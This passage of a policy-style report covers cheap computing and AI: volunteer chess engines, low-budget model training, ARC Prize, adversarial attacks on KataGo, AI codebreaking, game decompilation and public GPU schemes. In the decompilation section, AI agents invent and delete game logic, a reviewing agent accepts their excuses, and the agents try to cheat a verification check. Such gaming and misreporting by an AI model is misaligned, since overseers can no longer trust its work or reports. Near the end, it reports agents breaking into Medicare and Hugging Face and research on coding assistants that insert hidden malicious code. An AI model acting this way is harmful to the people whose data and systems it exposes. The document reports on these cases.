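Leela's volunteers run a program that downloads the current neural network, plays games against itself and uploads the records. A central server trains new networks on those games and sends them out. By mid-2025, Leela had played over 2.5 billion games, and volunteers were adding about a million a day. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on 44 million chess games, played on 5,000 TPUs in about nine hours. At a million games a day, Leela's volunteers would need 44 days to play that many, so DeepMind was almost 120 times as fast. Even so, Leela beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in May 2019, about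 17 months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero's win over an older Stockfish.

Fishtest needs a lot of computing because most improvements to Stockfish are now tiny. The number of games needed to detect one is roughly:

games = (2 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the improvement in the expected score per game, and s is the standard deviation of a single game's score. If 64% of games are draws, s is 0.3. An improvement of 1 Elo point raises the expected score by 0.00144, so the test takes about 174,000 games. At half a minute per game, one processor core would take two months, while a thousand donated cores would take about an hour and a half.

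Fishtest saves time by stopping a test as soon as the result is clear. As games come in, it calculates:

L = ln(probability of these results if the change helps ÷ probability if it doesn't)

The test accepts the change if L reaches 2.94 and rejects it if L falls to −2.94. These limits equal ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) and keep the chance of accepting a bad change, or of rejecting a good one, to about 5% each. Bad ideas usually fail early, which frees the volunteers' computers for better ones.

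Volunteers have given Fishtest more than 10,000 years of processor time. That would cost about $1 million at the 1.2 cents per core-hour that the developers of the poker program Pluribus paid. In the public training run for the Go program KataGo, which began in late 2020, volunteers' computers play the training games and test matches, and David Wu's central server trains the networks. The projects also help each other, since Stockfish's developers train its neural network partly on Leela's games.

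Self-play suits volunteers because each computer can work alone for several minutes and then send a small file. Language models are much harder to train on volunteers' computers because the machines ordinarily have to combine their results after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, each step means sending about 20 GB, which would take over two hours on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Newer methods exchange data far less often, and the company Prime Intellect used one in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. But its contributors supplied data-centre GPUs, not home computers.

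### What a small budget buys in language models

An amateur can now train a language model comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, for under $100. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent $73 renting eight H100s for about three hours to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI's training run would have cost about $43,000 at rental prices, so the cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. But GPT-2 can do little more than write fluent paragraphs, so the $73 model is useful mainly for learning how training works.

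Starting from someone else's open-weight model gets much better results. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers made s1 by retraining a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 at October 2026's price for completed H100 rentals. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, s1 scored 56.7%, ahead of the 44.6% that OpenAI's o1-preview had scored a few months earlier. On hard science questions, s1 scored 59.6% and o1-preview scored 73.3%.

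The $19 paid only for the last step of training. Alibaba had already paid to train the underlying model, and Google had paid to train the model that wrote the answers. The result also covers a narrow set of skills, so it is weak evidence that small teams can compete with a laboratory's general-purpose model.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest built around ARC-AGI, the puzzles on which OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public without any training.

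In the ARC Prize foundation's contest, entries run offline on the contest's own hardware, so entrants can't use closed models. The foundation reports that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the winner scored 24% at 20 cents per task. Some commercial systems scored much higher that year but cost much more. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and the start-up Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's system cost about 150 times as much per task as the contest winner's and scored slightly more than twice as high.

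The 2025 winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, are NVIDIA employees, not amateurs. They retrained a model with 4 billion parameters, and did much of the heavy computing before the contest's limits applied by using larger models to create practice puzzles. Below them, scores fell from 16.5% in second place to 6.7% in fourth.

People with tiny budgets have produced interesting results. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090. The model solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the easier, original version of the benchmark, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

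In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program that searches, without neural networks, for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. This comparison favors AlexNot because developers can study the public puzzles, while the winner was tested on hidden ones. In a better test, Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's 2025 entry, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

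In 2026, contest entries almost caught up with the best systems on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. For comparison, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists these scores as of April 2026:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Confluence Lab's system | 97.9% |
| Imbue's system, using Gemini 3.1 | 95.1% |
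| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |

Deep Think reached its score in February, about ten months before ARC Prize published the contest results. The scores don't all come from the same puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the contest winner's score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and the winner's developers had to publish a version that anyone can run offline.

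The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in simple video games without explaining the rules or the goal. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in that comparison but 100% with extra software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. This is encouraging for amateurs, because writing software around a model costs far less than training a new one.

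### Beating a Go program through a flaw

In February 2023, the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a Go program based on KataGo. Pelrine, an American ranked one level below the top amateur grade, had no computer help during the games. He had learned one trick that the superhuman program couldn't handle, so the score doesn't show that he was the stronger player in general. By the Elo formula, a 14–1 score would normally mean a lead of about 460 points.

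The player lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A beginner could see the threat, but ordinary training games almost never produce such a position.

Another program had found the flaw. Pelrine was on the team behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which trained a program to attack KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. The attacker beat KataGo more than 97% of the time at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs. More computing during play helped KataGo surprisingly little. Even when searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good hardware, KataGo lost about 72% of its games to the attacker.

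Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days on V100s, roughly 14% of what KataGo's training took. At Sarı's November 2026 price for old chips, that would cost about $57,000. The team could also see KataGo's evaluations during training, because Wu had released the program. So the amateur's achievement was winning over the board with a method that came from a professional research project. Once the method was public, other strong club players could learn it for free.

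KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published in 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others:

| Repair | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the trick to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Train KataGo against a series of new attackers | 81% |
| Use a different type of neural network | 78% |

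The repairs protected KataGo against some of the old attacks. But most of the successful new attackers used variations on the same ring, so KataGo had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general threat. An amateur who wants to exploit a repaired program would need someone to pay for a search for new attacks.

### Ciphers that nobody had time for

Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that Church gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, two jobs that different specialists usually do.

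The letter is about two dozen lines long and describes the positions of French and allied troops. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, the letter had been in an online archive and might have taken weeks to solve without digital tools. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He suggested that historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important problems to work on.

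Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the answer. Tomokiyo told AFP that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September 2026. The rest may remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to work from.

A readable result isn't always proof that a solution is right. If a cipher is short enough, several keys can turn it into sensible text. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave a rule for the length at which only one solution is likely to remain:

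minimum length = bits of information in the key ÷ redundancy per letter

In a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, the key contains about 88 bits. English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, because letters and words follow predictable patterns. Determining the key therefore takes at least about 28 letters of text. Ciphers with hundreds of code numbers have much larger keys, so they need much longer texts.

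This makes one of the autumn's other solutions less certain. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a two-line cipher from 1653 in 44 minutes. Within hours, a reader posted a link to a supposed refutation. The solution to Church's longer letter is more convincing, because a wrong key is unlikely to produce two dozen lines of plausible military information, and an experienced codebreaker checked the result.

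### Rebuilding the source code of games

Video games come as finished programs, which are very hard for humans to read or change. Decompilation means working backwards from the program to source code that programmers can edit. Hobbyists do it to fix bugs, move games to new machines or learn how the games work. In the strictest form, called matching decompilation, the new code has to produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte.

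Matching decompilation used to take volunteers years, even for a medium-sized game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that it suits AI agents because they can test each piece of code automatically and keep trying until it passes. It also notes that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the recently finished projects.

Maurice Heumann and several other hobbyists spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how three agents rewrote the code during the first month while a fourth reviewed their work. By the end of that month, they had covered about 80% of the game, and it could start up and load maps. But much of the code was wrong because the agents had invented some parts of the game's logic and removed others. The reviewing agent had accepted their written excuses without comparing the code with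 the original.

Heumann then added an automatic check against the original program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as the 2009 version of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check. They eventually reproduced 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly.

The project used between 600 and 700 billion tokens. Heumann, who didn't pay for them himself, put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions or at least $200,000 without. The higher figure is only about 30 cents per million tokens, so most of the tokens were probably text that the agents had already read, which API providers charge less to process. Even with that discount, subscriptions cut the cost by a factor of well over a hundred. Almost no amateur could afford a project like this if providers tightened their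 usage limits.

An exact match doesn't guarantee good source code, either. Willison describes a hobbyist who greatly sped up work on the game Snowboard Kids 2 by switching to Claude Opus 4.5. The hobbyist thinks a good match should also look like code a 1990s programmer would plausibly have written, which no byte-by-byte check can measure.

### Open problems in mathematics

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, used AI to solve problem 728 on a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about when some products of factorials divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro, then available with a $200 monthly subscription, produced the argument, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check. Barreto needed the skill to choose a suitable problem and notice that its original wording was unclear, but he did not have to find the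 proof himself.

Success is less common than these stories suggest. The mathematician Terence Tao estimated at the time that AI tools solved only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems that people tried. At a success rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

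Amateurs can also make progress in mathematics without a leading AI model. In 2024, an online group made up largely of amateurs proved that 47,176,870 steps is the longest a certain kind of very simple program can run if it ever stops. Members wrote small programs to sort through tens of millions of cases, and a member known only as mxdys completed a computer-checked proof.

Brute force costs far more. Also in 2024, Luke Durant, a former Nvidia engineer, used GPUs rented in 17 countries to find the largest known prime number. He spent about $2 million of his own money and qualified for a $3,000 prize. Cheap rental made the search possible for one person, but few amateurs could afford it.

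### Cheap checks and neglected targets

Most of these successes depended on many attempts and a cheap way to recognise the right one. On average, a success costs:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time. Each success costs about $200 if a computer can check the attempts for almost nothing, but $10,200 if an expert has to spend $100 of time on each one. Cheaper computing reduces only the $2, so it helps a lot with game code, which a computer can check, and much less with work such as historical arguments, which experts have to read.

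The check also has to measure the right thing. Heumann's agents spent a month making rapid progress by the wrong standard, and checking that the menu loads is a poor test of whether a game works correctly.

Amateurs also did best where better-funded groups weren't competing. DeepMind had stopped working on AlphaZero, historians lacked time to work on most ciphers, and a game's owner has little reason to rebuild source code it may still have. A laboratory can quickly end this advantage by running its best model on every problem in a list. The ARC Prize drew far more competition and money than the other examples, and NVIDIA employees won it in 2025.

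News stories also make amateur success seem more common than it is, because someone who solves a famous cipher is more likely to tell reporters than someone who pays for months of subscriptions and finds nothing.

### What the old communities lose

Cheap AI can damage the groups that made an achievement possible. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked volunteers' progress on decompiling games, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, had also written one of the programs that volunteers use to compare their decompiled code with the original.

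Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that Encounter accepted that AI can speed up the work considerably but wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". The main complaint was that people copied unfinished projects, completed them with AI and contributed nothing back. The site had shown each project's progress as a percentage, which motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but people now used AI just to raise the number.

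VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) adds that Encounter saw research as the main purpose of decompilation. Someone who has an agent produce a barely working version of a game may learn nothing about how the game was made. The word "closing" in VGC's title is a slight exaggeration. According to Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026), the site removed its public list and stopped taking new projects but still tracks existing ones.

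Codebreakers have had a similar experience. Tomokiyo was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because AI had made them look so easy. Another codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Once AI solves a cipher, no codebreaker can be the first to solve it, whereas chess players can still enjoy each new game even though engines have surpassed them.

Church, who had no background in codebreaking, described "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement". Cheap AI lets more people take part, but it takes away some of what made the hobby rewarding for those who had spent years learning it.

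### How contests outside chess limit spending

Many contests try to stop the richest entrant from winning automatically. The simplest way is to run every entry on the same hardware. An ARC Prize entry in 2025 used about $48 of computing on the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, or 20 cents per puzzle. In a 2023 contest for efficient language models, each team had to retrain an approved open model on one GPU in one day. The contest ranked entries that used a gaming card separately from those that used a data-centre chip.

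Limiting one resource can lead people to use more of another. The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest, limits models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller division. In 2024, the organisers found that entries that used more computing on the same text tended to score higher. The next year, they also limited how many times a model could go through the text.

Limits of this kind don't restrict spending on experiments either. Two ARC Prize entries may run on identical machines, but a team that tested a thousand versions beforehand has a large advantage over one that could afford ten. Organisers can reduce this advantage by making entrants share their work. In 2026, ARC Prize introduced prizes for the best open-source entries partway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest and awarded $37,500 in the first round. Everyone else could then build on those entries.

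Other contests rank entrants by cost. DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017, published the cloud bill for training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy. In 2018, a small team led by people from fast.ai, a group that teaches free programming courses, trained one to that accuracy in 18 minutes for about $40, faster than Google's best entry. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, so a cheap system can stand out without the highest score. But costs are hard to compare fairly when prices change or an entrant owns its hardware.

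Separate divisions work best when organisers can tell the entrants apart. AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, bans generative AI from its regular contests, but in 2025 it held a match between leading human programmers and an OpenAI model. The model came second to Przemysław Dębiak of Poland. In online contests, as in correspondence chess, organisers largely have to trust entrants to obey a ban on AI.

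## Would public computing widen access?

Public computing gives many university researchers and small companies more GPU time than they could afford to rent, but it does little for independent amateurs. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India have schemes that give GPU time away or sell it below the market price. Almost all of these schemes require applicants to belong to a university, a company or another recognised organisation.

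### The case for public provision

Some useful research, such as independent testing of commercial AI, needs more computing than a university can rent and wouldn't earn a company any money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the country's public computing scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to test whether an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert hidden malicious code while its work still looked normal. They concluded that the risk was real. A company that sells coding assistants has less reason to publish a result like that.

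Academics haven't always seen computing as their main problem. Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report, and more named talent than computing as a limit on their work. Large language models have since become much more important to the field. In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their computing 3 or lower out of 5, and only 10% could use H100s. The sample was small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

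CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown, estimated in 2024 that all the machines in the public NAIRR pilot were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000. No single research project could use more than a fraction of the pilot's capacity.

Public provision could also make researchers less dependent on a few suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. When GPUs are scarce, cloud companies tend to favour their largest customers, as some did in early 2026 when they stopped renting out single servers.

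But public schemes depend on many of the same companies. Nvidia makes most of the chips, and NAIRR relies partly on donated computing. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributions from Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's clouds as "on pause" in January 2026.

### The case against

Governments may be paying for something that would soon get cheaper anyway. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the cost of a given AI ability falls every year without public help, and that the GPUs India pays for will be outdated within a few years. Sahdev would keep the existing subsidies but spend any additional money on recording Indian languages and digitising archives, because some of that material will otherwise disappear.

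The argument is strongest for people who only want to run a model of a given ability. If the cost of that ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it falls by 33% to 44% in three months. Waiting three months would then save them about as much as India's maximum subsidy of 40%.

It is weaker for researchers who need a certain number of hours on a particular kind of chip. The advertised price of H100-generation chips rose 19% between October 2024 and November 2026, so a government that had bought them early would have done fairly well.

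Public clusters, however, age quickly. In 2024, the Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of NAIRR's computing power, and its operators planned to close it that October. Without Summit, CSET's total of 5,000 H100s falls to about 625. In October 2026, the UK replaced Dawn, a machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, about three years after it opened.

### How the main schemes work

The table compares the four schemes in 2026.

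| Scheme | Size | Typical award | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR pilot | About 1,360 H100s and similar GPUs, plus older chips | Varies, for up to 12 months | Free |
| EU: AI factories | About 24,000 GPUs in the largest machine, JUPITER | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Free for small companies |
| UK: AI Research Resource | 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, plus a newer machine, Zenith | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Free, but companies must cover other project costs |
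| India: IndiaAI Compute Portal | More than 38,000 GPUs | About 39,000 GPU-hours | About $0.95 an hour for an H100 with the full subsidy |

NAIRR provides access to several participating computers. Applicants send a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches each successful project to one of the computers. Dahan and colleagues say that a decision can take three months and setting up access another one to three weeks. Smaller "start-up" projects, which last up to three months, get an answer within two weeks. Projects must involve AI, and researchers must make the results openly available.

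By April 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years. NSF is now spending $35 million over five years on a centre to run the scheme, but this money can't buy hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, reported that NAIRR still lacked permanent status in law when the centre opened.

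The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with technical support. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that manages the machines, describes three levels of access for companies in *AI Factories Access Calls*: "Playground" for beginners and small companies, "Fast Lane" for medium-sized jobs, and "Large Scale" for companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours. The first two are first-come, first-served. Playground applicants get a decision within two working days, and EuroHPC JU promises Fast Lane applicants approval within four, according to *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. A separate route serves scientific research. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each.

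The UK allocates its smallest awards of public computing time partly by lottery. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the national research funding agency UKRI, describes how staff sort applications into three tiers. They give time to the top tier and some of the middle tier, drawing lots when there isn't enough for everyone. Larger projects could apply in 2026 for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours each, from a total of 8 million, which would cover 160 projects at the minimum or only five at the maximum.

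Demand for public computing from British start-ups far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 applicants to this government fund asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. The Isambard-AI supercomputer could provide about 48 million a year if every GPU ran continuously, so meeting these requests would take all of its capacity for about 17 months. But the time is free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less, and their requests probably overstate what they need.

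India has the opposite problem, with many of its subsidized GPUs unused. Private companies own the GPUs and bid to supply them at low prices, and the government pays part of each user's bill. In February 2026, *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the think tank Takshashila Institution, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, out of around 40,000. Eight months later, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted an official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

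India's usage figures are hard to reconcile. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects by August, an average of about 39,000 each. If 15,114 GPUs ran continuously, they would use all those hours in 26 days. Some of the GPUs may have been reserved but idle, and the companies building India's government-backed language models may have used others that the project figures leave out.

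India's widely quoted rate of ₹65 (67 cents) per GPU-hour seems to be an average across different chips, and an H100 costs more. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed a server with eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per GPU. If that is the price before the subsidy, a user who gets the full 40% pays ₹92. This matches the top of the range in Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026), which converts it to 95 cents. At that rate, an H100 costs about a third of October's market price of $2.74.

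The Takshashila Institution suggests that slow approvals may explain why so many GPUs are idle despite these prices. It says requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval once a month, but a committee has to review larger ones. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports another complaint, that users can lease GPUs for only seven days at a time, which is risky for anyone whose training job might run longer.

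### What an award is worth

The UK's smallest awards are 10,000 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's chips contain GPUs of the same generation as the H100, so the October rental price gives a reasonable estimate of their value:

10,000 × $2.74 = $27,400

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. As a share of that bill, the award comes to:

$27,400 ÷ $10,000,000,000 = 0.00027%

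Anthropic spends that much in about 22 seconds. The largest award in the UK's 2026 call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be worth $3.8 million, which Anthropic spends in about 50 minutes.

The same awards look much larger when compared with the projects described earlier. The 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train the champion-beating Stratego program Ataraxos three times. The 1.4 million would be just enough for the final training run of the 32-billion-parameter language model Olmo 3. Public computing can therefore support serious research, even though no award comes close to a leading laboratory's budget.

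People disagree about how widely to spread public computing time. In Singh's article, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India argues for giving it to a few strong teams, because scale matters so much in building frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, would first give researchers in language and safety a basic amount with few formalities. Balaji's approach makes sense if the aim is to build a national rival to the leading models, but Subbarao's would do more to widen access.

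### Can independent amateurs qualify?

Public computing programmes usually exclude amateurs who have no organisation. Every NAIRR user must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, non-profits, government bodies, and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. ACCESS, another US programme that allocates time on research computers, requires project leaders to be researchers or educators at graduate-student level or above.

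The UK describes its smallest awards as open to "individual research", but the project leader must be under contract to an organisation until after the project ends. Applications can't include a Gmail address. In India, individual researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers with five or more citations each) or a similar record. Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reports that at the launch the responsible minister named students among the intended users, but a self-taught adult would have trouble meeting the rules.

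Some amateurs could register a company. The EU's Playground access may then suit them best, since it is meant for beginners and applicants get a decision quickly. UKRI also offers 20,000 GPU-hours to small British companies developing AI products.

But a company may need money of its own. Under the rules for the UK's smallest awards, free computing can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small company's feasibility study. If the 10,000 GPU-hours count as $27,400, the project must cost at least $39,100, and the company must cover the other $11,700.

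Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because a public body needs to know who is responsible if someone misuses its machines. But many hobby projects would be rejected even without them. UKRI's assessors, for example, ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, and someone who wants to analyse chess openings would struggle to answer.

### Vouchers, free credits and open models

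The Takshashila Institution recommends vouchers that people can spend on any cloud service that meets common technical standards. Users could start immediately and choose their own hardware, and in return they would have to publish the models and data they produced.

Vouchers also prevent the government from paying for idle machines. This matters in India, where the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs and then hand it out as people apply. The real cost of that time depends on how much of it people use:

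cost per hour used = price per hour bought ÷ share of hours used

At the portal's price of ₹153 (about $1.58) an hour, an H100 that is always in use costs much less than the market price of $2.74. But if people use only 38% of the hours, the share of GPUs in use in February, each hour used costs about $4.20. Buying hours in advance is cheaper than vouchers only if people use more than about 58% of them.

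Vouchers work less well during a shortage. When on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026, extra vouchers would have raised prices without adding many GPUs. Without limits on where people can spend them, vouchers would also send more public money to the largest cloud companies.

API credits are probably the simplest way to help amateurs. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide, says that NAIRR already offers them for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The $27,400 from the UK example would give 274 people $100 each, and each person could make about 1,250 short requests to Claude Opus 5.5. Amounts this small would need little checking, and the users wouldn't have to set up any hardware. But researchers who want to study a model's internal calculations need more access than an API normally gives them. NSF funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared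 service that lets researchers examine these calculations in large models without renting the hardware.

Funding open-weight models helps the most people, because anyone can download the result without applying. But a model soon becomes outdated, users still have to pay to run it, and companies already give away models only a few months behind the best. Public money would therefore add more by funding work that companies do less of, such as publishing complete training data or building models for languages with few wealthy customers.

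India already supports 20 such projects, including several for Indian languages, but their developers keep the intellectual property rights. Its computing portal doesn't require users to share their models or data either. If India adopted NAIRR's rule that researchers must make their results openly available, its subsidies would also help amateurs who can't use the portal.

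## How can governments limit harm when strong AI is cheap to rent?

Governments can slow the spread of dangerous AI abilities and use the extra time to build defences, but they can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. In December 2026, most of the relevant US measures were voluntary or unfinished. The EU and California have binding rules, which apply mainly to the largest developers.

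### The period for building defences

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on computing. As costs fall, smaller companies and then individuals get the same abilities. Everyone else can prepare in the meantime, and the leading developers can help because they have better models than the attackers and can afford to run many copies at once.

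AISI calls this period "preparation time" and has found it is getting shorter for hacking. In the tests described in the sixth section, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

Finding a flaw in a piece of software is only the start of a defender's work:

time to spare = delay before the ability spreads − time to find the flaw − time to fix it − time for users to install the fix

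Suppose the delay is five months, and defenders need one month to find a flaw, one to fix it and two to get most users to install the fix. They would finish with a month to spare. If the delay shrank to three months, attackers would have a month in which many systems were still vulnerable.

Defenders may also start late. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer can miss a dangerous ability in its own model, which the public then discovers after release. A rival or a foreign government could also steal the model's parameters, which would immediately end the time defenders have to prepare.

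Attack may stay easier than defence in some fields, however long defenders have to prepare. A software company can write one fix and send it to every user. Biology is harder, because even a very good model might not find a treatment for a harmful substance that a weaker model had helped to design. Any treatment would then need testing and manufacturing. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for AI abilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting those abilities.

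### Has cheap access increased misuse?

Criminals have used cheap AI in at least one major attack, but it is unclear whether cheap access has increased the total number of attacks.

The major attack was on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that it exposed personal data, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories, of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Officials believe the attacker used Artex, a Chinese program whose AI agents look for weaknesses in a network.

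The attack may have had wider effects. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. The drop isn't a measure of theft, and some customers may have moved their money for unrelated reasons.

The attacker used a closed model as well as open-weight ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security company CrowdStrike linked the attack to two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and to Grok 4.6, a closed American model. Without the open-weight models, the attacker might have relied more on the closed one.

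South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". That may be true in general, but the police had not identified the attacker when he said it, so nobody could tell how much skill this attack had required. To measure the effect of cheap access, researchers would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without it, which they can't do from a single case.

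Some serious incidents in 2026 did not involve cheap access. According to Australian officials, OpenAI's own agents broke into the country's Medicare database, which holds personal data on most Australians. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model. But simulated networks often lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond, as AISI points out about its own tests. These results are useful for planning because they show what a model might be able to do, but they don't measure how often people use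 AI to commit crimes.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

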